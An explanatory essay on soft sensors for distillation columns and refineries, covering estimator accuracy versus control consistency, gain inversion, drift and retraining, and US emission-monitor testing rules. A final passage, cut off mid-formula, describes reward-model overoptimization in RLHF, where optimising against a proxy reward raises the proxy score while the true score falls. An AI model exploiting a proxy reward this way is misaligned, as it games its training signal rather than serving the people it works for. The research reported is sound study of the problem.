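Engineers calibrate one sensor for each tray on records in which only the steam varied, with a standard deviation of one unit. Tray A's temperature has no random fluctuations, so it explains all the variation in propane. Tray B's fluctuates at random by about 1.5 °C, so it explains only 2²/(2² + 1.5²), or 64%. Such differences are realistic. In *Composition Estimator in a Pilot-Plant Distillation Column Using Multiple Temperatures*, Mejdell and Skogestad (1991) found that temperatures in the middle of the column fluctuated about ten times as much as those at the ends, mostly because of liquid flow and mixing on the trays.

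Sensor A is clearly more accurate than sensor B. When the feed changes, a controller using sensor A adds half a unit of steam, which returns tray A to 60 °C and removes 0.2 points of propane. The display then reads 2.0%, but the product contains 2.4%. Halving or doubling the sensor's slope would make no difference, because its estimate would still be 2.0% only at 60 °C. With sensor B, the controller adds 1.4 units of steam, which removes 0.56 points and leaves the product at 2.04% on average. The fluctuations on tray B disturb the steam a little, but they largely cancel over time because integral action adds up many readings.

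### Six components and 61 training runs

Pannocchia and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated column with 60 stages that separated a mixture of six hydrocarbons. In normal operation, each product contained 0.5% of the main component that belonged in the other product. They built a training set of 61 runs, changing the distillate rate, the heating, the feed rate, the feed composition and the pressure one at a time. Each estimator used the condenser pressure and one tray temperature. Some estimators were linear, and others included a squared term.

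They measured accuracy by explained variance, which is essentially King's performance index as a percentage. In the main test, the controller controlled both products at once by adjusting the distillate rate and the heating. The table gives the average size of the offset over four changes in feed composition. Offsets are in thousandths of a mole fraction, so normal impurity is 5. Stages are numbered from the top, and the feed enters at stage 32.

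| Estimators | Top product: stage, explained variance | Bottom product: stage, explained variance | Top offset | Bottom offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | – | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Most accurate, curved | 5, 99.1% | 55, 97.7% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Most accurate, linear | 10, 57.3% | 50, 56.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Most consistent, linear | 42, 5.6% | 15, 3.3% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Most consistent, curved | 13, 94.2% | 43, 83.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

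The most accurate pair left offsets of about 30% of the normal impurity, but the least accurate pair, which explained almost none of the variance, left offsets of only 6% to 8%.

The derivation accounts for most of this. The feed changes did not alter the condenser pressure, so the only readings that moved were two temperatures, one for each product. The offset therefore depends on which two stages the controller holds and hardly at all on the fitted formulas. The last two rows of the table are close to a direct test of this. One uses stages 42 and 15, and the other uses 13 and 43, nearly the same pair with the roles swapped. The linear version is very inaccurate because it estimates the top product from a temperature below the feed and the bottom product from one above it, yet the average offsets are the same.

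So accuracy itself did no harm, and the curved estimators at stages 13 and 43 were accurate and had small offsets. They would be the better choice in practice, since operators also need a believable number on the display. The test covered only disturbances, however. The fitted slope does matter after a setpoint change, and an estimator that explains 5.6% of the variance would probably do badly.

Explained variance was a poor guide partly because the swings in the training data were so large. In a separate test of the top product alone, a 10% fall in feed rate with no control raised the impurity from 0.5% to about 10%. The training runs included feed changes of up to 30%, so an estimator could score well by tracking large swings, but a working control loop depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point.

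Mejdell and Skogestad also give a physical reason to avoid measuring temperature at the ends of a column. The products there may be so pure that the temperature hardly responds to the remaining impurity, while pressure and the other components still affect it. But if the thermometer is too far from the end, the feed and the product at the opposite end dominate its reading.

The fitted formula does matter in the single-product test. For the six disturbances that did not change the pressure, the average offset was 1.6 thousandths at stage 5, 1.05 at stage 7, 0.73 at stage 10 and 0.63 at stage 15. The linear estimators at stages 10 and 15 left smaller offsets than the curved ones at stages 5 and 7, even though the linear ones explained less than 60% of the variance and the curved ones explained about 99%.

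Pressure changes reversed the ranking. When the pressure fell by 8%, the linear estimators left offsets of 33.6 and 20.7 thousandths, and the curved ones left 2.0 and 1.3. The estimator was now estimating one quality from two changing readings, temperature and pressure, so K no longer cancelled. The controller held a combination of the two readings constant, and the fitted formula determined how much the temperature should shift to allow for the pressure.

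### Adding correlated temperatures

If using one temperature measurement leaves an offset, an obvious remedy is to use several. Pastore, Brambilla and Pannocchia (2003), in *Estimator Design with PLS Model for Consistent Control of Refinery Main Fractionators*, tried this on a simulated crude distillation unit, which splits crude oil into naphtha, kerosene, light and heavy gas oil, and a residue. For each of the four lighter products, they estimated the temperature at which 95% of the product has evaporated.

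They judged consistency by a ratio. The numerator is how far an adjustment moves when the controller cancels a disturbance's effect on the estimate, and the denominator is how far it would have to move to cancel the effect on the true quality. The ideal is 1, and a negative ratio means the controller moves the adjustment the wrong way. With four adjustments and five disturbances, each set of estimators has 20 ratios. The last two columns below give counts of these ratios, based on the published values.

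| Readings for each product | Explained variance, naphtha | Explained variance, light gas oil | Ratios between 0.5 and 1.5 | Negative ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature where the product leaves the column | 82.3% | 49.9% | 4 | 6 |
| Three most correlated temperatures | 92.3% | 97.4% | 0 | 9 |
| Two temperatures and pressure | 96.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 6 |
| Three temperatures, pressure and liquid-to-vapour ratio | 97.2% | 99.1% | 14 | 3 |

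Using the three correlated temperatures almost doubled the explained variance for light gas oil but made the control actions much worse. When the feed rate changed, the controller would have moved the light gas oil flow 55 times as far as necessary. The most extreme ratio of the controller's move to the necessary move was −2,622. Ratios that large can arise when the estimate barely responds to the adjustment, or when the necessary move is close to zero, so they exaggerate the damage in some cases. Negative ratios are a more serious fault, because they mean the controller would have moved a flow in the wrong direction.

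Adding the pressure and the ratio of liquid to vapour inside the column helped because these carry information the temperatures lack. For feed-rate changes, the four ratios then lay between 0.85 and 1.48. The estimators still got three signs wrong, including one for kerosene when the furnace temperature changed.

Hori, Skogestad and Alstad, in *Perfect Steady-State Indirect Control*, worked out how many readings a plant needs. In a linear, steady-state model, a weighted sum of readings can cancel every disturbance if there are as many independent readings as adjustments and disturbances combined. The invented column has one adjustment and one disturbance, so two temperatures are enough. The estimate

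0.044 × (change in A) − 0.222 × (change in B)

matches the change in propane exactly, whether the cause is the steam or the feed.

The thermometers have to respond differently to steam and feed changes, though. Suppose the second thermometer is next to tray A, where a unit of steam also adds 1 °C and the feed change subtracts 0.51 °C instead of 0.50. An exact combination still exists, but its weights are 39.6 and −40, so an error of 0.1 °C in either thermometer shifts the estimate by about four percentage points of propane. Hori and colleagues recommend using the most independent readings, or extra readings to average out the errors.

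Neighbouring temperatures can still be useful if their difference has a physical meaning. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 23*, describes a column that separates propane from butane, with thermometers on two nearby trays. Regression on both temperatures gave one a negative coefficient, which looks wrong, since butane in the propane should increase with temperature. King rewrote the formula to use one temperature and the difference between the two. A large difference indicates good separation and hence less butane, so a negative coefficient makes sense. The two temperatures usually moved together, and the only two exceptions looked like outliers. King warns that discarding such records can make a sensor unreliable just when conditions become unusual.

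### Estimates that turn back on themselves

A curved estimator can fit the data better than a straight line, but its slope may reach zero and then change sign. Engineers call the slope the gain, and this change of sign gain inversion. Pannocchia and colleagues found an example in an estimator that used the temperature at stage 16. As the temperature fell, the estimated impurity fell until about 73.8 °C, then began to rise.

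To see what a controller does with such a curve, take an invented one with the same turning point:

estimate = 3.5 + 2(T − 73.8)², in thousandths.

The loop starts at about 74.7 °C, where the estimate is 5, and the operator lowers the setpoint to 3.

1. The estimate is 2 above the setpoint, so the controller reduces the distillate rate. This cools the tray and lowers the estimate.
2. At 73.8 °C the estimate reaches its minimum, 3.5. It is still 0.5 too high, so the controller keeps reducing the distillate rate.
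3. Below 73.8 °C, further cooling raises the estimate. At 72.8 °C it is 5.5, although the true impurity has continued to fall.
4. The gap is now 2.5, larger than at the start, so the controller pushes harder in the same direction.

The distillate rate keeps falling until it reaches a limit or an operator intervenes. Disturbances can have the same effect even when the setpoint stays fixed. For example, a change in pressure moves the whole curve up or down, which can lift its minimum above the setpoint. A linear estimator has the same slope everywhere, so it has no such minimum.

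Linear estimators can still give the controller a target that the column cannot reach. When Pannocchia and colleagues lowered the pressure by 8% in the two-product case, the most accurate linear estimators would have reached their setpoints only if stage 10 warmed from 68.9 to 72.5 °C and stage 50 from 88.7 to 91.1 °C. The column could not reach both temperatures at once, so the controller would have kept raising the distillate rate and cutting the heating.

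Three of the four pairs had this problem, including the consistent linear pair that had handled feed changes so well. Only the curved estimators at stages 13 and 43 had reachable targets, both within half a degree of the column's temperatures without control. Even then, the offsets were 3.8 and 3.2 thousandths, large compared with a normal impurity of 5 thousandths. Pannocchia and colleagues suggest adding the liquid-to-vapour ratio as a reading, as in the crude unit.

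Engineers can rule out gain inversion by making the estimator monotonic, so that it always rises or always falls with a given reading. Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, do this by building the slope first. A standard component of neural networks is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose value always lies between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of such components therefore has limits that software can calculate from the weights. Turner and Guiver use such a sum as the slope and integrate it to get the estimator. One of their examples is

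estimate = log(cosh x) + 1.1x.

The curve's slope is tanh x + 1.1, which lies between 0.1 and 2.1. During fitting, the software can keep both limits on the same side of zero. Far outside the fitting data, the curve becomes a straight line instead of bending unpredictably.

Turner and Guiver worked for Aspentech, which sold a controller using this design, and they are openly hostile to ordinary neural networks in their paper. They report more than 30 applications in polymer plants but no trial against a competing method. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on those commercial claims, but it covers only the sign and size of the slope. A monotonic estimator with one reading per quality leaves the same offset after a disturbance as any other estimator using that reading.

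### Different estimators for displays and controllers

In *A New Class of Model-Based Static Estimators*, Ghadrdan, Grimholt and Skogestad added measurement noise to the theory and derived the best linear estimator for each use. The best estimator for a display was a poor one for a controller, because the two uses require noise to be treated differently.

For tray B in the invented column, the correct slope for steam changes would be −0.2 points of propane per degree if the thermometer were noiseless. Ordinary regression on the noisy readings gives −0.128, because part of any reading is likely to be noise and a smaller slope reduces the average error. That slope is sensible for a display, but suppose the sensor drives the controller and an operator lowers the setpoint from 2.0% to 1.5%. The estimate reaches 1.5% only when tray B has warmed by 3.9 °C, which takes almost two units of steam,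 and the actual propane in the product falls to 1.22%. With a slope of −0.2, it would have settled at 1.5%.

Ghadrdan and colleagues prevent this by requiring their closed-loop estimator to respond to each of the controller's adjustments exactly as the true quality does. Among the estimators that meet this requirement, they choose the one that disturbances and noise affect least.

The test case was a linear model of a two-component distillation column with eight temperature measurements. On an uncontrolled column, the estimator designed for monitoring had a typical error of 0.0168, slightly lower than the 0.0187 of the estimator designed for closed-loop use. When each estimator drove the controller, the monitoring estimator's error rose to 0.1972, while the closed-loop estimator's remained 0.0187.

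Those estimators came from a known model of the column. When Ghadrdan and colleagues fitted estimators to 32 simulated samples instead, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Every method fitted to records from an uncontrolled column, including ordinary regression, had a closed-loop error between 0.018 and 0.020. When fitted to records from a column whose true composition was already under control, ordinary regression had an error of 0.173 and their own method had an error of 0.067. Oddly, ordinary regression did well on uncontrolled data even though the model-based monitoring design for that same case did badly, and Ghadrdan and colleagues don't explain why. They conclude that the new estimators are broadly comparable with established regression methods when engineers have only data.

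Pannocchia and colleagues had another reason to avoid records from a controlled column. When a controller holds a tray's temperature constant, that input has almost no variation to fit.

### From simulated columns to physical tests

The consistency calculations describe where a column settles, not how far the product deviates before then. A column with a new disturbance every hour may never settle. The formulas also assume linear responses. Pannocchia and colleagues checked their estimators on a full nonlinear simulation, but they changed one thing at a time, mostly by 10%. Engineers also need to know how disturbances affect the true quality, which a plant rarely measures. Pastore and colleagues propose choosing the sensors on a simulator and then fitting the coefficients to plant data.

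Leaving measurement noise out of a simulation can lead to a bad choice of tray for the thermometer. Ghadrdan and colleagues give the example of a methanol–water column whose bottom product is 99.99% water. The product boils at about 99.9965 °C, and pure water at 100 °C. In a noiseless simulation, the composition could be calculated exactly from the temperature at the bottom, but in a real column a measurement error of just 0.0035 °C would be enough to make the product look like pure water.

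Mejdell and Skogestad provide some physical evidence from an 11-tray pilot column that separated ethanol from butanol. They fitted one estimator to 32 simulated runs and another to 17 real ones, then fed the simulation-based estimates to the controller while they changed the setpoints, feed rate and feed composition. The controller kept the estimates close to their setpoints. But laboratory analysis showed that the true composition of the bottom product moved well away from its estimate at a new operating point, even though they had corrected the estimator's bias before the test.

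They also calculated what the other estimator would have reported. It followed the bottom product much better without any bias correction, even though the experiments behind it were about half a year old. The two estimators differed mainly in their weight on the feed-tray temperature. The simulation had assumed the feed entered as liquid at its boiling point, whereas the real feed entered at a fixed 91 °C. In this case the more accurate estimator also looked better for control, although it never drove the controller in that test.

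Recent work outside distillation has also found that estimates that are accurate offline can fail when used for control. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, simulated a system that reduces drag by blowing and sucking fluid through a wall. A neural network estimated the flow just above the wall, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true values on held-out data. Once its estimates controlled the blowing and suction, the correlation fell to zero within about 15 to 20 control cycles, and the simulation soon broke down. The network made small errors in fine-scale motion that hardly affected its offline score. The blowing and suction fed those errors back into the flow, which corrupted the network's next inputs.

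Removing the fine-scale errors stabilised the loop, but drag fell by only 14.6%, compared with 22.7% for a controller that used the true flow. Retraining the network twice on data from its own control loop raised the reduction to 19.7%. For this retraining, the simulation supplied the true flow at every cycle. A plant with three laboratory samples a day could not supply true values that often.

*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 participants steered a cursor with signals from their forearm muscles. The best controller calibrated to the individual user recognised gestures with 90.6% accuracy offline, and the best uncalibrated one with 73.1%. The two types did not differ significantly in how often participants reached the target, and every uncalibrated controller produced straighter,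 steadier paths than every calibrated one. This result may not transfer to a plant, because people can see an error on the screen and correct for it, while the disturbances in a column do not adjust to reduce error.

Offline tests better identify which estimator will work best for control when they include the corrections it will receive in use. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) compared six position estimators for a simulated robot under 24 sensing conditions. In replays of a recorded route with the usual landmark measurements, the most accurate estimator was also the best for steering in 19 conditions. When those measurements were withheld for 20 steps, the most accurate estimator was the best for steering in only six.

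## A cracking unit and audited emission monitors: drift, retraining and withdrawal from service

A soft sensor that works well when installed can become inaccurate as the plant changes. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) compared seven sensors on more than two years of records from a refinery in Bratislava. Near the end of the records, six newly designed sensors drifted away from the laboratory results, while the refinery's own simple sensor stayed close to those results.

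The records came from a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. One of its distillation columns separates three-carbon hydrocarbons from heavier ones, and the refinery wants to know how much of the main impurity is in the stream leaving the bottom. Instruments recorded 32,061 sets of readings between 2016 and 2019, but the laboratory measured the impurity only 181 times.

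The refinery's sensor used three inputs: the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, and the heat supplied per unit of feed. Mojto and colleagues designed six alternatives from eleven candidate inputs. The simplest was ordinary regression on all eleven. Principal component analysis (PCA) and partial least squares (PLS) compress correlated readings into fewer combinations before the regression. LASSO and two versions of subset selection drop inputs that add little to the prediction.

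Mojto and colleagues tested the sensors in two ways. The first was to split the samples at random into a fitting half and a test half, 50 times over. The second was to fit the sensors to the earlier half of the records and test them on the later half. The table gives root-mean-square errors on a normalised scale, and the share of test samples that would have triggered a bias update because the laboratory result differed significantly from the estimate. They counted these updates without applying them, so the errors are those of uncorrected sensors.

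| Sensor | Inputs, random / by date | Error, random | Updates, random | Error, by date | Updates, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery's own | 3 / 3 | 0.121 | 28.4% | 0.117 | 28.4% |
| Ordinary regression | 11 / 11 | 0.105 | 23.0% | 0.120 | 29.7% |
| PCA | 11 / 11 | 0.104 | 24.3% | 0.096 | 21.6% |
| PLS | 11 / 11 | 0.106 | 23.0% | 0.104 | 24.3% |
| LASSO | 7 / 5 | 0.106 | 24.3% | 0.099 | 20.3% |
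| Subset selection | 6 / 4 | 0.106 | 27.0% | 0.099 | 23.0% |
| Subset selection, cross-validated | 5 / 4 | 0.110 | 24.3% | 0.099 | 23.0% |

When the data were split randomly into halves, the new sensors had errors 9% to 14% lower than the refinery's. The difference in updates is small. The percentages fit a test half of 74 samples, so the range from 23% to 28% is only 17 to 21 updates.

The drift appeared in the test by date, over roughly the last 19 samples. Operating conditions seem to have changed considerably, and the estimates from all the new sensors moved away from the laboratory results at different rates. Most of the new sensors still had lower average errors than the refinery's sensor over the whole later half, so an engineer looking only at those averages would have missed the drift.

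Mojto and colleagues attribute the simple sensor's success to its robustness but don't identify what changed in the column. A change in the bottom pressure might explain why the LASSO and subset-selection sensors drifted, since they had dropped that reading, but the PCA and PLS sensors used all eleven readings and drifted too. A more general explanation is that every extra input adds a relationship that has to stay the same for the estimate to remain accurate.

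The discrepancy was smaller in the random test, where the fitting half included some samples from the late period. The available readings therefore held at least some of the information needed to follow the change. Mojto and colleagues conclude that a bias update would have been enough in practice, which is plausible, but they did not measure the errors after correction.

A second unit at the refinery, which treats heavy oil with hydrogen, shows more clearly why the test by date matters. The refinery's sensor there used a single temperature, adjusted for pressure. When the data were split into random halves for fitting and testing, all six alternatives beat this sensor, with errors of 0.085 to 0.087 against 0.105. In the test by date, only the PCA sensor beat it, with an error of 0.103 against 0.114, and the other five had errors between 0.145 and 0.190. A random split tests a sensor on conditions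 that its fitting data already cover, but a working sensor may have to estimate quality in new conditions.

### Why soft sensors decay

Drift is a common complaint in industry. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a 2009 survey of 439 soft sensors, three quarters of them on distillation columns. The problem engineers named most often was loss of accuracy from changes in the process, at 29% of the total. Changes in operating conditions made up another 7%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how many sensors failed. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, discuss a survey in which process changes and operating conditions also head the list of practical issues, alongside differences between individual pieces of equipment and doubts about reliability.

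A process can change while its operating conditions stay the same. For example, a catalyst loses activity or scale builds up on equipment, so the same temperatures and pressures give a different product. Urhan and Alakent (2019), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames*, add changes in raw materials and the seasons to these causes. When the operating conditions themselves change, the old relationship may still hold where engineers fitted it, but the plant is now running under conditions that the fitting data did not cover.

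The estimate can also go wrong when the process hasn't changed. According to Lawrence and colleagues, engineers who see poor estimates first check the input data for failed instruments, transmission faults, outliers and plant upsets. They examine the model only if the inputs are sound. This order matters because refitting the model to readings from a broken thermometer builds the fault into it, and the estimates will be wrong again once someone repairs the thermometer.

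The reference measurement may also be at fault. Kano and Ogawa note that plant staff usually blame the soft sensor when it disagrees with an analyser, although a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong. In *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation*, Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues paired a soft sensor at an ethylene plant with a monitoring system that tests whether the sensor is still valid. Such a system can check whether the inputs still vary together as they did in the fitting data. If they do, and the estimate suddenly disagrees with the analyser, the analyser is worth checking.

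### Refitting on recent data

Once engineers have ruled out faulty instruments, the easiest repair is a bias update, which suits an error that is about the same size in all operating conditions. Lawrence and colleagues report that bias updates are more popular than retraining. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors in their survey of publications were adaptive, meaning they updated their parameters as new samples arrived.

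If the error varies with the inputs, the weights themselves need to change. A moving-window method refits them to the most recent samples, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. A recursive method adjusts the existing weights after each sample. Both need enough varied recent samples, which plants often lack.

Short windows can make it hard to separate the effects of inputs that move together. Engineers measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one input's variation that the other inputs explain. A factor of 100 means that the variance of the input's fitted weight is 100 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. Urhan and Alakent calculated these factors for a polyethylene plant with three reactors. Over all the records, the largest factors were between 15 and 20. In windows of 50 or 60 samples, the median was between 70 and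 295. In data from a water-treatment plant, however, the median in the windows was lower than the figure for the full records.

In data from a debutaniser, windows shorter than 50 samples produced errors of about 0.5 to 1, compared with about 0.08 to 0.16 for fixed models fitted to at least 250 samples. The short-window models used seven readings and six earlier values of each, so they had 49 inputs and hardly any more samples than inputs. In models with few earlier values, errors also rose steeply as the window grew, probably because it mixed samples from different conditions. Urhan and Alakent handled abrupt changes by enlarging the window 20% at a time until the new operating point resembled the data inside it.

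A controller can make recent data uninformative even when there are plenty of samples. In the invented column from earlier, propane falls by 0.4 points for each degree of warming on the tray. Suppose engineers refit that slope to 30 samples whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The slope's standard error is approximately

σ/(sₓ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the random error, sₓ that of the temperature, and n the number of samples. If the temperature varies by 1 °C, the standard error is 0.02. If a controller keeps the variation down to 0.05 °C, the standard error is 0.37, almost as large as the slope itself.

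Adding a second input doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the controller holds the estimate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exactly at s, while the true quality is g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ plus a constant. Then, for any number λ,

g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ = (g₁ + λw₁)x₁ + (g₂ + λw₂)x₂ − λs.

Infinitely many choices of weights therefore fit the records equally well once the constant is adjusted. The refitted sensor may look accurate until an operator changes the setpoint, when the choice of weights starts to matter. Records that include deliberate setpoint changes avoid this problem because s varies in them.

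Torgashov and Skogestad used physical knowledge to fill the gap for a pair of refinery columns. They fitted a detailed simulation to the plant, used it to find a plausible range for each weight, and kept every refit within those ranges. On test data, a model refitted on a moving window explained 81% of the variation in product quality with these limits and 68% without them. The unrestricted version was barely better than a model refitted to all earlier records, which explained 65%.

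The limits also made the weights much steadier. For the bottom pressure of one column, the fitted weight had a standard deviation of 1.1 with all earlier records, 5.3 with the moving window and 0.6 with the limits. For a pressure in the other column, the limits reduced the standard deviation from 4.6 to 0.02. New samples therefore hardly affected that weight, which helps only if the simulation is accurate about that pressure's effect.

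Recursive methods have further weaknesses, according to Kano and Ogawa. One abnormal sample can spoil the weights, and a long spell in a narrow operating range can fit the sensor so closely to that range that it fails elsewhere. The methods also work poorly after abrupt changes. Engineers at a Japanese ethylene plant refitted a sensor on a petrol column every day to estimate aromatic compounds such as benzene. After about 100 days, a change in compressor pressure left a lasting gap between the estimates and the laboratory results, despite the refits.

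An alternative, just-in-time modelling, stores past samples and builds a new local model for each estimate. The version at this plant chose samples whose readings were related to one another in a similar way to the current readings. Over 300 days its root-mean-square error was 0.90 percentage points, against 1.33 for the recursive sensor. The comparison did not include a simple bias update, which might have removed much of the lasting gap with far less effort.

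### Rebuilding the sensor or returning to the laboratory

Refitting can't help if the inputs lack the necessary information. At the Bratislava hydrogen unit, the sensors predicted one stretch of about 60 laboratory samples poorly, even when their fitting data included samples from that stretch. Mojto and colleagues concluded that the refinery needed to investigate the plant and reconsider which inputs to use. This failure is good evidence for a rebuild, whereas the late drift at the cracking unit shrank without any new instruments.

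Rebuilding a sensor takes a lot of work. In the Japanese survey, 43% of the problems that engineers named concerned collecting data, preparing it and building models. A new sensor with more inputs may also be more accurate at first but less robust, as at the cracking unit, so it needs testing on later records before it replaces the old one.

Until the sensor is fixed, the plant can take it out of the control loop and have operators adjust the process using laboratory results. This makes sense when an important input has failed, when the plant is running outside the range that engineers tested, or when the sensor's errors are larger than the variation it is supposed to control. The disadvantage is that laboratory results are slow. The Japanese petrol column usually had one laboratory analysis a day, so operators had to keep it a safe distance from its limits, which made it less efficient.

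### Bounded corrections from plant logs

Plant operators may know why a sensor has gone wrong before the laboratory has enough samples to show it. They record changes of ore, reagent or equipment in their shift logs, but an ordinary soft sensor can't use those notes. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, designed a correction system, ROAM, that can. It leaves the original model unchanged, which matters in plants that must retest a validated model after any change.

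At the start of each operating period, a language model reads the logs, the maintenance records and a few diagnostic signals. It assesses whether the estimates are likely to have any of five faults: a fixed offset, a wrong scale, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, or a change in how the model's internal state relates to the target. For each fault, it gives a direction, a strength and a confidence. ROAM turns these into a starting guess with an uncertainty, then updates the guess as sensor evidence and delayed true values arrive. ROAM shrinks the correction when the uncertainty is large or the plant appears to be far from familiar conditions. When there is too little evidence, it returns to the original estimate.

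Zong and colleagues tested ROAM on scenarios from a mine-waste thickener in Nanjing, where the target was the concentration of the slurry leaving the bottom. They fitted seven kinds of model only to data from normal operation. When a fault was barely visible in the input readings, ROAM reduced the average error of all seven by about 20%. The gains were less consistent on a simulated penicillin process.

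The logs contributed little to this improvement. In a test with one model, ROAM started from a neutral guess and still achieved 97% of the full system's reduction in error on hidden faults. Most of the benefit came from the delayed true values and sensor evidence, so a plant with only a few laboratory samples a day should benefit less. Zong and colleagues found almost no difference between language models from four developers.

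The limits on the correction had a much larger effect. Without them, the error on hidden faults fell by 77% instead of 20%. But when the feed load changed in a way already visible in the inputs, removing the limits made the error 9% higher than the uncorrected model's, whereas the full system, with the limits, had reduced it by 18%. Tight limits prevented harmful corrections but left most of the hidden error in place. Zong and colleagues do not claim that their limits always guarantee an improvement, and they expect the method to work less well when several things change drastically at once.

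### Emission monitors with tests fixed in advance

In all these cases, the plant's staff decide when a soft sensor needs repair. US rules give a company less choice when it uses a soft sensor to show that it is obeying pollution limits. Such a sensor, called a predictive emission monitoring system, estimates the pollutants in a chimney from operating data, normally using at least three inputs. *Performance Specification 16* (2017), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets out how owners must test any such system installed since April 2009.

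The owner must finish fitting the model before the initial test, which compares the monitor with an approved reference method at low, middle and high load. A monitor used only to report when emissions exceed a threshold needs at least nine comparisons, three at each load. One used to show continual compliance with a limit needs at least 27, nine at each load. Owners who make extra comparisons may leave out up to three per load in the longer test, or three in total in the shorter one, but must still report them.

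The main criterion is relative accuracy. Let d̄ be the average difference between the reference and the monitor, s_d the standard deviation of the differences, and n the number of comparisons. Then

relative accuracy = (|d̄| + t·s_d/√n)/(average reference value),

where t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine comparisons. The second term in the numerator allows for the uncertainty in the average difference. The result must be no more than 10% when the monitor reads above 100 parts per million (ppm), and no more than 20% between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference must be no more than 2 ppm.

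Monitors used for continual compliance are also tested for bias at middle load. If the mean difference d̄, taken as reference minus monitor, is greater than t·s_d/√n, the owner must multiply all later readings by a correction factor. The correction therefore applies only to monitors that read too low, whereas a refinery's bias update normally adjusts readings up or down.

Suppose nine comparisons have an average reference value of 150 ppm and the monitor reads 6 ppm too low on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 6 ppm, the uncertainty term is 4.6 ppm. The monitor passes with a relative accuracy of 7.1%, but the owner must correct the bias because it exceeds the uncertainty term. If the standard deviation is 9 ppm, the uncertainty term rises to 6.9 ppm. The monitor still passes, at 8.6%, but the same 6 ppm bias no longer needs correction. At a standard deviation of 12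 ppm, the monitor fails with a relative accuracy of 10.1%. Noise can therefore keep the bias test from detecting a bias, but it also makes the monitor more likely to fail the relative accuracy test.

For continual compliance, the monitor must also pass an F-test at each load, which compares the spread of its readings with that of the reference values at a 95% confidence level. The correlation between the readings and the reference values across all loads must be at least 0.8, though EPA waives this requirement if the process can't vary enough for a useful test. Correlation, like R², can be high despite a large error of scale, but the relative accuracy test would detect that error.

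After certification, the owner has to follow a schedule:

| Check | When | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensors | Daily | Identify faulty inputs and inputs outside the approved range |
| Short audit | Each quarter without an annual test | Average of at least three 30-minute comparisons within set limits |
| Annual test | Yearly | At least nine comparisons at normal load, with the same accuracy limits as the initial test |
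| Recertification | After a failed audit or annual test, or a change that could significantly affect emissions | Repeat the initial tests within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first |

For the daily check, the owner can compare duplicate instruments, use a model that predicts each input from the others, or check readings against known values. The owner needs EPA's permission to replace a failed sensor's readings with calculated ones. If a new sensor for an important input gives different output from the old one, the owner must run another test like the annual one. If a monitor passes a full year of audits and the next annual test, the owner may run one short audit the following year instead of quarterly audits, which resume after a single failure.

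Before the initial test, the owner must also state a minimum and maximum for every input and support them with data or calculations. EPA calls this range the operating envelope. The owner can't use readings taken outside it to show compliance, even if every instrument is working properly. If the owner can't justify the stated range, the monitor is valid only for the conditions that occurred during the initial test. A monitor certified for one fuel can't automatically be used for another. If an owner developed a monitor for 80% to 100% of a unit's capacity and later wants to run the unit at 50%, the owner must test the monitor again.

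### Discretion and fixed rules

The operating envelope removes a decision that refinery engineers usually make for themselves. At the Bratislava cracking unit, such a rule might have flagged the late period before the laboratory results revealed a problem, if the change had pushed any input outside its earlier range. It would have missed a process change that left every input within its normal limits, which only new reference measurements can detect.

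Fixing the tests in advance also makes it harder for the owner to excuse a bad result. A company may save money if its monitor reads too low, so it has a reason to call an unfavourable comparison an outlier or put off a repair. EPA's limits, minimum numbers of comparisons and deadlines apply whatever the result. But the owner still arranges the tests and can service the instruments shortly before a scheduled audit.

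A refinery has less reason to deceive itself about its product, since customers may also test the product. Its engineers can also respond sooner and choose a repair that suits the fault. The cracking unit had up to 90 laboratory results a year, spread over many days. EPA's normal schedule requires only 18 comparisons a year, made on four occasions, so a fault that begins just after an audit can last three months if the daily checks miss it.

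The later tests are also narrower than the initial one. The annual test takes place at normal load and omits the F-test and the correlation, so a monitor could develop a wrong slope, become inaccurate at low and high loads, and still pass. Operators who adjust the burners to lower the monitor's reading create another risk, because the adjustments may lower the reading more than the pollution. Comparisons at several loads, made while operators are using the monitor this way, would be more likely to reveal both problems.

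## Repeated human labelling in RLHF: the AlpacaFarm experiments

Much of the evidence about soft sensors comes from simulated columns, where engineers know the true composition at every moment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up a similar simulation for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the target. They could then measure the target as often as they liked during training, using only computing time. The same measurements with people would have required a very large number of labels.

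The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

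Either way, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves describe the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − c·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − c·log d)

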